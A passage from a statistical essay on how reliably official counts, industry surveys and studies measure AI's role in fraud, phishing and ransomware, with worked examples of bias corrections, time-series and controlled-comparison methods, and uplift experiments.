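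The average loss was about US$40,000 for AI-related complaints and about US$20,000 for the rest. Perhaps AI helps fraudsters take more from each victim, as in the invented country where AI frauds cost 50% more. Fraudsters may also use AI mostly in types of fraud that always caused large losses, such as false investments. People who have lost a lot of money may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to contain a keyword. Readers can't tell from the FBI's totals which of these explanations are correct.

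The figures do allow a useful calculation. Losses of all kinds rose by 26 per cent in 2025, or about US$4.3 billion. Suppose that every dollar of the US$893 million depended on AI, and that AI had caused no losses at all the year before. The labelled cases would then explain

893 / 4,300 = 21 per cent

of the rise. That is the most they can explain, and both assumptions are generous. If AI had already caused losses of US$300 million in 2024, the maximum would fall to 14 per cent. If half the money in the labelled cases would have gone to fraudsters with older tools anyway, it would be 10 per cent. Anyone who says that AI drove the rise in American fraud losses must therefore be relying mainly on cases that the FBI did not label.

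The label may miss many AI-related losses. For AI to explain the whole rise, losses that depended on it would have to be nearly five times the labelled amount, so victims and keyword searches would have caught only about one dollar in five. That is plausible. Technology companies, which have the files and staff to review them, marked only one AI-generated image for every 14 that NCMEC found, and a fraud victim who receives a fluent email cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote it. The labelled cases therefore explain at most 21 per cent of the rise, but AI could explain more. A better estimate would require investigators with access to the original messages and recordings to find out how many cases the label misses.

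### What INTERPOL's 55 per cent counts

INTERPOL's full assessment suggests that its figure of 55 per cent for Africa is not a share of cases, although INTERPOL's own announcement and *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026) both reported it as one.

INTERPOL sent a survey to 49 African member countries, and 36 replied. The assessment's 55 per cent combines two answers, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently". The accompanying chart also has bars for "rarely", "never" and "not sure". These answers seem to describe how often each country's police see AI, rather than the share of frauds that involve it.

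The arithmetic also fits this reading. Seventeen countries out of 36 is 47 per cent, and three out of 36 is 8 per cent. Nearly all the other percentages INTERPOL takes from the survey also correspond to a whole number of countries out of 36. Twenty out of 36 would be 56 per cent, not 55, so somebody seems to have added the rounded figures of 47 and 8. Almost certainly, then, officials in 20 countries said they saw AI in cybercrime occasionally or frequently, and INTERPOL turned this into a statement about 55 per cent of cases.

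The share of cases involving AI can't be calculated from these answers. Assuming every country had the same number of cases, AI would feature in 9 per cent of them if "frequently" meant 50 per cent of cases, "occasionally" 10 per cent and the remaining answers 1 per cent. It would feature in 28 per cent if those answers meant 80, 40 and 5 per cent. Both results are compatible with INTERPOL's 55 per cent, and neither accounts for some countries having far more cybercrime than others, as Nigeria does compared with Lesotho.

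The attributable-fraction formula, p × (RR − 1)/RR, needs the share of cases that involved AI (p) and the risk ratio (RR), and the survey provides neither. The table shows the attributable fraction for INTERPOL's figure, taken at face value, and for the two invented shares.

| Risk ratio | If AI featured in 55% of cases | If in 28% | If in 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 28% | 14% | 5% |
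| 5 | 44% | 22% | 7% |

The answers could also understate AI's role because, by INTERPOL's account, most investigators in these countries have had no training in recognising AI-generated content. INTERPOL says it compared the survey with data from security companies to remove reporting bias. Those companies mostly count things like malware, infected devices and unpatched systems, and such counts rarely show whether criminals used AI.

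The claim that AI drove the rise in losses has even less support. The loss totals match the tallies of two police operations, and INTERPOL described the 2024 tally as losses "worldwide", so it doesn't measure what people in Africa lost. In its full assessment, INTERPOL used AI-facilitated scams to explain the increase in the number of victims, without a footnote. Microsoft published the figures in 2025, and the Nigerian newspaper THISDAY repeated them in *AI Agents, Deepfakes Digital Twinning Put Africa on High Risk Alert* (2025), but neither attributed the rise to AI in the passages that gave the totals. INTERPOL seems to have added that explanation itself, and by the time of its press release it had extended the explanation to the losses as well.

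### Asking the victims of ransomware

Semperis, a company that sells security software, published a survey of ransomware victims in October 2026. According to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), criminals had used AI in attacks on 84 per cent of the victims surveyed. The respondents were 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. They all worked for organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families*).

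The article's headline applies the 84 per cent to attacks, but its first sentence applies it to victims. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), like the headline, gives it as a share of attacks. The share of attacks and the share of victims can be very different, because 69 per cent of the organisations had suffered more than one successful attack within a year. If one firm suffers five attacks, one of them involving AI, and another suffers a single attack that also involves AI, both victims have experienced AI but only two of the six attacks involved it.

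It is also unclear what counted as AI. Semperis reports that 40 per cent of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and that 44 per cent said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. The two numbers add up to exactly 84, which could be a coincidence, or respondents may have had to choose one answer. But if respondents could give both answers and Semperis added them up, the true share could be anywhere from 44 to 84 per cent. The two answers also describe different things. An attacker who breaks into a company's chatbot has not necessarily used any AI, just as the hackers of the dating-advice app Tea did not need any.

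The survey covered only victims, so it can't show whether attackers with AI succeed more often. That would require a count of failed attacks too. Respondents reported that 87 per cent of attacks targeted the systems that manage logins and passwords, and 37 per cent involved threats against employees' families or friends. One attack can have all these features, so the headline's logic would equally well link ransomware to login systems. Semperis also found that 59 per cent of organisations paid a ransom, down from 69 per cent the year before and 78 per cent in 2024. This fall fits badly with the idea that AI has made extortion steadily more effective, though AI may still have helped attackers if victims now have better backups.

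The main difficulty is that victims often can't tell whether attackers used AI. A company's security team can see which account the attackers used, when they logged in and which files they copied, but usually not what was on their screens. Some uses of AI leave traces, such as a cloned voice in a recorded call, but a team that finds a well-written email and some tidy code can only guess. Proofpoint, another security company, surveyed security professionals for its *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026). In that survey, 65 per cent of ransomware victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. To confirm that, they would need to know how well the same criminals would have done without AI.

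People who investigate break-ins tend to be more cautious. Sophos' *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the company's casework and data from its customers, concludes that AI is helping attackers carry out familiar operations faster, and that evidence of entirely new types of attack is limited. Sophos sells security services too, so its interests do not explain the difference. The reason is probably that its investigators can check logs, while survey respondents rely on impressions. The two findings may be compatible, since AI could play a small part in most attacks and still change few of them.

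### The ransomware paper that MIT withdrew

An earlier figure for ransomware fared much worse. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper, attributed 80.83 per cent of some 2,800 ransomware incidents to criminal groups that used AI. It was written by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based security products. The figure circulated for months with the authority of MIT's name before anyone well known in the field publicly objected.

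In the autumn of 2025, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who follows ransomware groups closely, complained that the paper presented almost every major ransomware group as a user of AI without giving evidence. He said his own monitoring showed this was untrue. The paper also included Emotet, an old malware family that he regarded as long defunct. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, ridiculed the paper's title and methodology.

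MIT replaced the paper with a notice saying that the authors were updating it in response to reviews. One of them, Michael Siegel, told the technology news site The Register that the paper's main points were that criminals were using more AI in ransomware attacks, that somebody should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare for it now. Those points are reasonable, but if somebody still needs to find a way to measure the use of AI, the paper's figure, given to two decimal places, can hardly be a measurement of it.

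Even with good evidence about each group, the method would have exaggerated the share of incidents, because it labelled the criminals and then counted all their attacks. Suppose ten groups carry out 280 attacks each, and eight of the groups have each used a chatbot once, to tidy up the English in a ransom note. Labelling by group would count 80 per cent of the 2,800 attacks as AI-related, while labelling by attack would count only eight, or 0.3 per cent. Labelling by group is reasonable if, for example, police want to know how widely criminals have adopted AI, but it can't show that AI was present in four out of five attacks, let alone that those attacks depended on it.

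Semperis's figure of 84 per cent, from a year later, is close to the earlier one but does not confirm it, because they are shares of different things. The earlier figure is a share of incidents, labelled according to who carried them out. Semperis's is a share of organisations, labelled according to what an employee remembered or suspected, and it may include attacks on the victim's own AI systems. Both measurements are faulty, and they could easily agree without either being right.

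### How far a labelled share can be from the real one

At best, each of these figures estimates how many cases AI was present in. Even that estimate depends on how many AI cases the label misses and how many other cases it catches by mistake. If d is the share of AI cases that receive the label, f is the share of other cases that receive it wrongly, and p is the true share of cases that involved AI, then

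labelled share = p × d + (1 − p) × f

and therefore

p = (labelled share − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applying it to the FBI's 2.2 per cent with invented error rates gives the following true shares.

| Other complaints wrongly labelled | If the label catches half of AI cases | If it catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
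| None | 4.4% | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5% | 14% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.5% | 2.7% |

The same 22,364 complaints could thus mean that AI featured in one fraud in 200 or in more than one in five. Because there are so many other complaints, wrongly labelling just one in 50 of them would produce about 20,000 false AI cases, nearly as many as the FBI counted. False labels can outnumber the real cases when AI is rare, but missed cases matter more when AI is common and hard to notice. American fraud in 2025 was probably closer to the second situation, though nobody has published the error rates needed to settle the question.

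Trends in these counts are at least as easily distorted as the counts themselves. Suppose AI is used in a steady 20 per cent of frauds, and newspaper coverage of voice cloning raises the share of those cases that victims recognise from 5 to 25 per cent. Even with no false labels, the share of all frauds labelled as AI-related would rise from 1 to 5 per cent. A police force would report a fivefold rise in AI fraud although criminals' use of AI had not changed. A change to a reporting form, a new legal duty, a prominent court case or officer training of the kind INTERPOL recommends could have the same effect.

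The labelled share could also stay flat or fall while the use of cloned voices grows, because victims may notice fewer of them as they improve. Investigators who once listened for signs such as a flat tone or odd pauses would need new methods to keep finding the same proportion.

Despite these problems, surveys and complaint counts are useful because they cover many cases, including small ones that no journalist would write about. When false labels are rare, a labelled count gives a minimum number of cases that involved AI, since any cases the police missed would only raise the total. A low labelled share is only weak evidence that AI matters little, because victims can't see much of what fraudsters use it for. The FBI's 2.2 per cent therefore doesn't show that worries about AI fraud are overblown.

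Counts can also be more useful when the people who compile them describe what AI did in each case. NCMEC's table of 2025 reports is far more informative than the total of 1.5 million, because it separates old images in training data from attempts to create new ones. NCMEC also reports that it knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material from 2024 and 2025, and that in many of these cases the offender was somebody in the child's life. That figure is much smaller than the others, but it counts children rather than ticked boxes. It doesn't exactly measure the harm AI added, because an offender with photo-editing skills could have made some of the same images by hand, though few of the offenders probably had the skill or patience.

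A complaint centre could estimate the error in its AI labels at little expense. Each year, trained investigators could examine the original messages, recordings and payment records for 500 complaints drawn at random from all those received, whether or not they mention AI. If the investigators found AI in 60 of the 500, the true share would probably lie between 9 and 15 per cent. Comparing their findings with the victims' own words would give estimates of d and f for correcting the full count. The investigators would still miss some AI-written text, but because they would look equally hard every year, a rise in their figure would be much better evidence of growing use than a rise in the number of people who type "AI" into a form.

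## Comparisons before and after AI, and between users and non-users

To estimate how many frauds there would have been without AI, analysts can extend the trend from before the AI tools arrived, or they can look at offenders, countries or types of crime that the tools didn't reach. The first approach fails if something else changed at the same time, and the second fails if the groups with and without the tools were already different.

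### Forecasting from the past

Many health researchers use a method called an interrupted time series to judge laws that reached a whole country at once. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital admissions for acute heart problems, they fitted a trend to the months before the ban and extended it to forecast admissions without the ban. Admissions after the ban were about 11 per cent below the forecast.

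The usual equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Here Y is the number of cases in period T, T₀ is the period when the change happened, and X is 0 before the change and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the jump at the change, and β₃ is how much the trend shifted afterwards.

Suppose a country has 1,000 frauds a month and the number grows by 10 each month. In month 24 a voice-cloning tool comes out, the number jumps by 60, and from then on it grows by 15 a month. A year later the forecast from the earlier trend is 1,360 frauds and the actual number is 1,480, so the method's estimate of the tool's effect is 120 extra frauds that month.

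The equation above is the version in Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini's *Corrigendum* (2020). Their original article multiplied β₃ by T instead of T − T₀. With the invented figures, that would change β₂ from a rise of 60 to a fall of 60, because the steeper trend would start at month 0 in the formula, and β₂ would have to cancel out its first two years. Anyone who reads a coefficient as "the immediate effect" should check which version the analyst used.

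The 120 extra frauds are an effect of the tool only if the old trend would otherwise have continued, that is, if nothing else affecting fraud changed around month 24. Slow changes, such as an ageing population, matter little because they are already part of the trend. Sudden changes, including changes in how officials record cases, can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Even the Italian study had a possible confounder, since hospitals had been gradually adopting a new blood test for heart damage.

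Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise researchers to decide in advance what shape of effect they expect, because those who try several shapes on the same data may find one that fits by chance. A smoking ban can plausibly cause a sudden drop in heart problems, since the short-term effects of smoke on the heart disappear quickly. Criminals need time to hear about a new tool, learn it and work it into their schemes, so one would expect the trend in crime to bend upwards over months.

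### The jump after ChatGPT's release

Two information-systems researchers applied this method to AI and cybercrime in 2025, with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the break. They collected 464 million reports, from January 2022 to October 2023, from AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report internet addresses that have attacked or spammed them. They also used 281,115 reports, from January 2021 to October 2023, from Chainabuse, a website where people report cryptocurrency scams. The table gives the weekly results, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

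| | Malicious addresses (AbuseIPDB) | Cryptocurrency scams (Chainabuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week at the start (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Weekly trend before the release (β₁) | +14,110 (−454 to 28,700) | +4.2 (1.3 to 7.2) |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | +722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Change in the weekly trend afterwards (β₃) | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,961) | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) |

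By the week of the release, the fitted trend for malicious addresses had reached about 4.6 million reports, so the jump was about 24 per cent. For cryptocurrency scams it was about 76 per cent.

The excess in malicious addresses shrinks by 16,670 reports a week, so the initial 1.12 million extra reports would be gone after about 67 weeks, in March 2024. The data stop after 48 weeks, when the excess was down to roughly 330,000, or 6 per cent above the forecast. Over those 48 weeks, about 13 per cent of reports were in excess of the forecast. After the jump, the actual number of reports fell by only about 2,600 a week, because the earlier trend of +14,110 a week changed by −16,670. The excess shrinks mainly because the forecast keeps climbing, and the data before the release are too noisy to establish that reports were climbing at all.

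The researchers suggest that the excess may have shrunk because people became more aware of AI scams and security software improved. Better software is a possible cause, but awareness seems less likely because many of these reports concern automated attacks on servers, which administrators' software logs whether or not anyone is watching for AI.

### What else could explain it

The model puts the jump at ChatGPT's release, which is too early, because few criminals can have done much with it by then beyond trying it out. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum. They found the first mention of AI in the bank fraud community 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the money laundering community 27 months after. Both communities are small, with roughly 1,500 posts each in eight years, and offenders can use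 a tool without discussing it. The forum's hacking and general fraud communities also took up AI far more readily. Still, such late mentions are hard to reconcile with more than a million extra reports a week from the outset.

If the equation has only one break, a rise near that date will also show up as a jump at the break. If reports had jumped in October 2022 or January 2023, the fitted model would still show a large β₂ at the end of November. The usual test is to rerun the analysis with false dates. If a break in September produces a jump of similar size, the jump at the release date is weak evidence that the release caused the rise.

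Seasonal patterns can also distort the comparison. The AbuseIPDB series begins in January 2022, so its only December comes immediately after the release, and the researchers could not tell whether reports rise before Christmas every year. A seasonal peak could not have kept reports high until the following October, but it would have made the jump look larger and the later decline steeper.

Administrators can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new users could add many reports without any increase in attacks. AbuseIPDB publishes only the latest 30 days of data, and the researchers reconstructed the rest from copies in the Internet Archive. If the Archive saved the pages more often after some date, the totals could change even if the number of attacks did not.

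Chainabuse opened on 18 May 2022 with "hundreds of reports", according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (2022). But the study's Chainabuse series starts in January 2021, and its fitted trend implies about 49,000 reports before the site existed. These probably came from Bitcoinabuse.com, an older site. TRM Labs (2023) announced its purchase of that site, and the merging of the site's past reports into Chainabuse, on 11 October 2023, the day after the study's data end. If the earlier reports did come from there, the series joins an old website to a new one that opened half a year before the break and was still attracting users. This would be another detection effect, because growth in the new site's popularity would look like growth in scams.

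The Chainabuse totals also don't match. In this type of regression, the fitted values must add up to the same total as the data. They add up to about 470 million for AbuseIPDB, close to the 464 million reports collected, but to only about 163,000 for Chainabuse, well short of the 281,115 collected. The researchers may have removed bulk submissions or duplicates, which would be sensible, but they don't mention this when describing the data, and the size of the jump could depend on what they removed.

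FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Its customers could not withdraw their money, which gave fraudsters many anxious people to approach with fake offers to recover it. Other investors had a new reason to suspect and report anything that looked odd. In weekly data, a method that relies on when the change occurred can barely distinguish the two events.

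The study has no control series, meaning a set of reports that ChatGPT could not have affected. Reports of old computer worms could have served as one, because some of these worms still attack addresses all over the internet without anyone writing new code. If those reports had also jumped by a quarter in December 2022, the cause would almost certainly be a change in reporting. If they had stayed flat, the evidence that AI caused the rise would be much stronger.

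### What the researchers' checks cover

Weeks that are close together tend to resemble each other, which can make the interval from an ordinary regression too narrow, so the researchers repeated both analyses with a model that allows for this. The estimated jump in malicious addresses stayed at 1.12 million, with a slightly wider interval of 518,000 to 1.72 million. The jump is therefore unlikely to be random noise, but this check can't establish whether ChatGPT caused it, because a real jump caused by Christmas or by new users of the website would also pass.

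For cryptocurrency scams, the study also controlled for the price of Bitcoin, since a high price attracts both investors and fraudsters. The estimated jump fell only slightly, from 722 to 700 reports a week, but its interval widened to between 58 and 1,342. The later growth, which the abstract describes as sustained, was no longer statistically significant (13.6 a week, with an interval from −10.2 to 37.4). The price control addresses one rival explanation, but not the most worrying one, which is the fake recovery offers after FTX's collapse. The collapse pushed Bitcoin's price down, so a model in which higher prices mean more scams would predict fewer scams afterwards, while those offers would have produced more.

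The researchers warn that causality "must be interpreted with caution" and that data of this kind often leave out confounders. This warning is right, and it fits the results better than the rest of their discussion, where they treat the surge as support for their theory of how AI amplifies criminal intent. The study is fair evidence that reports on both sites rose around the end of 2022, but weak evidence that AI caused the rise.

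### "1,265 per cent more phishing since ChatGPT"

A better-known claim makes the same comparison without the statistics. In October 2023 SlashNext (2023), a company that sold protection against malicious messages, reported a 1,265 per cent increase in phishing emails over the 12 months from the last quarter of 2022. The release described this as an increase since the launch of ChatGPT, but the headline of Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023) made a causal claim: "ChatGPT Led to a 1,265% Jump in Phishing Attacks". Two years later *Send to which account?* (2025), a research paper about using a language model to waste scammers' time, still cited the figure from the trade press.

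An increase of 1,265 per cent means almost 14 times as many phishing emails. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext didn't disclose how many emails it was checking at the start and at the end. It did report an average of 31,000 attacks a day over the year. If that average covers the same emails, the count must have started at between 4,000 and 6,500 a day, depending on whether growth was steady or accelerating. People send about 350 billion emails a day, so a few big new customers, or a better filter, could have multiplied a count that small. If SlashNext had scanned ten times as many emails by the end of the year, for instance, the rate of phishing per email would have risen by only 37 per cent.

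SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that SlashNext had recorded a more than 41-fold increase in malicious emails between ChatGPT's launch and May 2024, including a rise of 341 per cent in the last six months. These figures imply that malicious emails were at about nine times their original level in late 2023, but the company's earlier report had them at nearly 14 times by September of that year. The two reports may define malicious emails differently, or the number may have dropped sharply between September and late 2023. Either would make the series a poor way to detect a chatbot's effect.

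Independent counts look quite different. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an international industry association, counted about 1.35 million phishing attacks in the last quarter of 2022 and about 1 million in the third quarter of 2023, the start and end of the year SlashNext measured. *ALHD* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written Arabic, cites the group's figure of 932,923 for the third quarter of 2024. By the second quarter of 2025 the count had risen to about 1.1 million, still below its level when ChatGPT came out. Phishing complaints to the FBI did not surge either. There were about 300,000 in both 2022 and 2023 and about 193,000 in 2024.

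These counts don't prove that phishing emails stayed level. The Anti-Phishing Working Group mainly counts fake websites, and one website can serve ten thousand emails or ten million. AI may also have made each message more convincing without increasing the number of messages, and people may have grown tired of reporting them to the FBI. But a 14-fold increase in phishing across the whole internet should have shown up in at least one of these counts. SlashNext's number much more likely reflects its own customers and filters.

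### "AI scams are 4.5 times as profitable"

The World Economic Forum article that blames AI for the rise in cyber fraud attributes this multiple to INTERPOL, but it comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, which compared two groups of scammers over the same period. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, scam operations with links to AI vendors took an average of US$3.2 million each, compared with US$719,000 for those without.

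Those figures are revenues. A gang that takes in US$3.2 million may pay hundreds of staff, buy software and lose a large cut to money launderers, so the figures don't show which group made more profit. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* nonetheless describes AI-enabled scams as 4.5 times more profitable.

According to Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, Chainalysis counted known scammers as AI users only if they had bought AI tools with payments it could see on a blockchain, the public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Scammers who used a free chatbot or paid for one by card therefore count as non-users, which could make AI's effect look smaller than it is.

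A more serious problem is that large operations are probably more likely to buy AI tools. Suppose there are 100 large gangs that take US$5 million each and 900 small ones that take US$500,000 each, and that AI makes no difference to what any of them earns. If 60 per cent of the large gangs and 5 per cent of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers are 60 large gangs and 45 small ones, with average takings of US$3.07 million. The non-buyers are 40 large gangs and 855 small ones, with average takings of US$701,000. The buyers take 4.4 times as much on average, almost the multiple that Chainalysis reported, even though AI has no effect on earnings in this example.

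Larger operations are also more likely to be labeled as AI users. An operation with hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets makes more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot one to an AI vendor.

According to figures published by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, operations with AI links took US$4,838 a day in 35.1 transfers, while the others took US$518 in 3.89 transfers. The AI-linked operations received nine times as many payments, but the average payment was almost the same size, at about US$138 compared with US$133. If AI's main effect were to make victims send more money at a time, the gap per transfer should be wider.

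Chainalysis compared different operations, and a gang with nine times the staff would produce the same numbers. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* interprets the gap as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". That is a reasonable hypothesis, since a chatbot could let one person keep up many conversations at once, but the comparison doesn't test it.

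The 17 per cent rise in the PYMNTS headline probably comes from comparing scam revenue of US$14 billion for 2025 with US$12 billion for 2024, the figures ForkLog reports. But the 2024 figure was US$9.9 billion when Chainalysis first published it, and the company expects the 2025 figure to exceed US$17 billion once more data arrive. Comparing first estimates with each other gives a rise of about 41 per cent, and the revised figures give about the same. The average payment rose from US$782 to US$2,764. If the totals and averages cover the same payments, the number of payments must have fallen by about 60 per cent, which is odd if AI was letting scammers reach far more people. The summary in the OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) blames AI-assisted impersonation for the entire US$14 billion, which these figures do not support.

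Chainalysis could test the claim much better with data it already has, because blockchain payments are dated. Burns Koven (2026), of Chainalysis, told the US Senate that this transparency makes it possible to measure whether action against scams is working. The same data could be used to measure what AI adds. Analysts could compare each operation's daily takings before and after its first purchase from an AI vendor, then compare that change with the change over the same months at an operation of the same size that had not yet bought anything. This would not be conclusive, because a gang might buy software in the same month that it hires 50 people, but it would remove the most obvious effect of size.

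### Frauds that fell while AI spread

Some types of fraud that AI should make easier have not grown much. UK Finance reports that British losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, fell from about £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, then rose by 12 per cent in the first half of 2025. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission received about 1.4 million reports of identity theft in 2021 and 1.1 million in 2024. In Hong Kong, both the number of deception cases and the losses fell in 2025.

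The total also depends on what banks, telephone companies and police did, so concluding from it that AI has made no difference would repeat the mistake of the 1,265 per cent claim in reverse. British banks now check whether the payee's name matches the account, and since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims, which gives them a strong reason to stop doubtful payments. American identity theft was unusually high in 2021 partly because criminals were claiming pandemic benefits in other people's names, so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

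Suppose a country would have had 1,000 frauds in a year, but new bank checks prevent 30 per cent of them, leaving 700. If AI helps fraudsters succeed 20 per cent more often, the country records 840 frauds. That is 16 per cent fewer than 1,000, but AI caused 140 of them, or one in six.

A falling total puts some limit on how large AI's effect could have been. If AI had doubled fraud in that country, the other measures would have had to cut it by 58 per cent to bring the total down to 840. People would probably have noticed a cut that large. Falling figures are therefore decent evidence against claims that AI had a very large effect, but very poor evidence against claims that it had a modest one.

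It is also unclear how to treat defences that exist because of AI. A bank may introduce call-backs because it fears cloned voices, and call-backs also stop ordinary impersonators. An analyst who holds defences fixed would count only the frauds that AI added. A minister who wants to know AI's overall effect on fraud would also subtract the frauds that the new defences prevented. The two can reach opposite answers from the same data, so each needs to say which question they are asking.

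### Comparisons that would do better

The most useful improvement to a before-and-after comparison is a comparison group. In a difference-in-differences study, analysts measure the change in a group that the tool affected and subtract the change in a group that it didn't. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession or a new reporting form, cancels out.

Language is a promising basis for such a study because, before chatbots, fraudsters abroad often wrote clumsy messages in languages with few speakers but could get fluent English more easily. The figures in this invented example are phishing losses per 100,000 people.

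| | Before chatbots | After chatbots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a little-spoken language | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| English-speaking country | 300 | 360 | +60 |

If fraud rises from 300 to 360 cases per 100,000 people in an English-speaking country, and from 100 to 180 in a country with a smaller language, the difference in differences is 20 cases per 100,000. But cases in the English-speaking country rose by 20 per cent, and the same percentage rise would have taken the other country from 100 to 120. On that calculation, chatbots added 60 cases. Both calculations rely on what *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* calls the "parallel trends" assumption, that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The first assumes the same change in the number of cases, and the second assumes the same percentage change. Analysts can look at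 several earlier years to see which fits better. English-speaking fraudsters use chatbots too, so either figure would measure only the extra effect on the smaller language.

Analysts could also compare phone impersonation with card theft, as in the coherence test above, but displacement complicates this comparison. If thieves switch methods and commit ten fewer card thefts and ten more phone frauds a month, the comparison shows a difference of 20 although the total number of crimes hasn't changed.

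Differences in access to AI models could also help. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT taken offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023, so researchers could in principle check whether fraud fell and then recovered. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of reversal when an intervention ends. But the offender's access matters rather than the victim's, and Italians receive fraudulent messages from all over the world. Fraudsters in Italy could also get round the block with a virtual private network.

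When no single country makes a good comparison, analysts can combine several. *Synthetic Control Methods for the Evaluation of Single-Unit Interventions in Epidemiology* (Bonander, Humphreys and Degli Esposti, 2021) explains how an algorithm chooses a weighted mixture of other places that resembles the affected place before the change. Suppose a criminal voice-cloning service adds country A's language when A has 100 frauds per 100,000 people. Country B has 80 and country C has 130, so a mixture of 60 per cent B and 40 per cent C also has 100. A year later B has 90 and C has 140, so the mixture has 110. If A has 125, the estimated effect is 15 frauds per 100,000 people. A real analysis would match many earlier months and repeat the exercise for places the service didn't reach, to see how often a gap that large appears by chance.

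Synthetic controls need places that the tool hasn't reached. ChatGPT spread across most of the world within months, so the method is better suited to narrower events, such as a cloning tool adding a new language or police raiding the market that sold it.

Statisticians are still refining these methods. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (Linden, 2026) adds a second control group to remove bias that remains after the first comparison. For example, an analyst could measure how much more phone fraud rose than card theft in country A, then subtract the same difference for a country where the cloning service doesn't work. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) compares four ways of including a control series in the analysis, using simulated data that includes cases where the usual assumptions fail.

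Both papers come from health research. The figures newspapers quote most often about AI and fraud are not based on any of these designs, although banks already hold much of the necessary data. A bank operating in ten countries has records of the date, amount, type and often the language of every fraud its customers report, and of when it changed its own defences. An analyst could use those records to compare fraudulent calls in languages that voice-cloning tools supported early with those in languages the tools supported later, leaving out the months when the bank introduced new checks.

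## Experiments on how much AI helps an offender

Experiments avoid most of the problems of comparisons over time because the researchers decide who gets AI. They give an AI tool to one group but not to a control group, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. Researchers call the difference uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do a task with AI than with the tools they had before. Its size depends on what the control group used instead of AI, which headlines seldom mention.

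### The choice of control

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) divided 101 people into four groups, sent each group a different kind of phishing email and counted how many people clicked the link.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing emails, not tailored to anyone | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
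| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as the generic ones, but no more than the experts' emails. A company that sells email filters could cite the first comparison and a sceptic the second, and both would be accurate.

Each control group represents a different kind of offender. A group with no help represents someone who would have no help without AI, but almost nobody with an internet connection is in that position. A group with web search represents a beginner who would otherwise have looked things up, and a group with older software represents a fraudster who already has a phishing kit. Comparing AI with a skilled human is relevant to a gang that already employs a good writer.

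If AI-written phishing emails only match expert-written ones, an expert who switches to AI gets no more clicks per email, and the resulting frauds replace ones that would have happened anyway. An unskilled fraudster who would otherwise have sent generic emails gets 54 clicks per 100 emails instead of 12, so AI accounts for 42 of the 54. If the sender would not have attempted fraud at all without AI, it accounts for all 54. The match with experts is therefore reassuring only if experts send most phishing, and the trial cannot show whether they do.

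The trial is also too small to show that AI and the experts did equally well. With about 25 people in each group, AI could have been as much as 28 percentage points better or worse than the experts. The evidence that AI beat generic email is much stronger, since even the low end of the plausible range is an advantage of about 19 points. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same four click rates, so citing both papers means citing the same trial twice.

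Biologists have run good trials with web search as the control. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks, with email and messaging apps blocked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices answered about 5 per cent of computer-based biology tasks correctly with the internet alone, and over 17 per cent with AI added. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. Researchers could use the same design for fraud, with consenting volunteers as the targets.

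### Newer trials of phishing and romance scams

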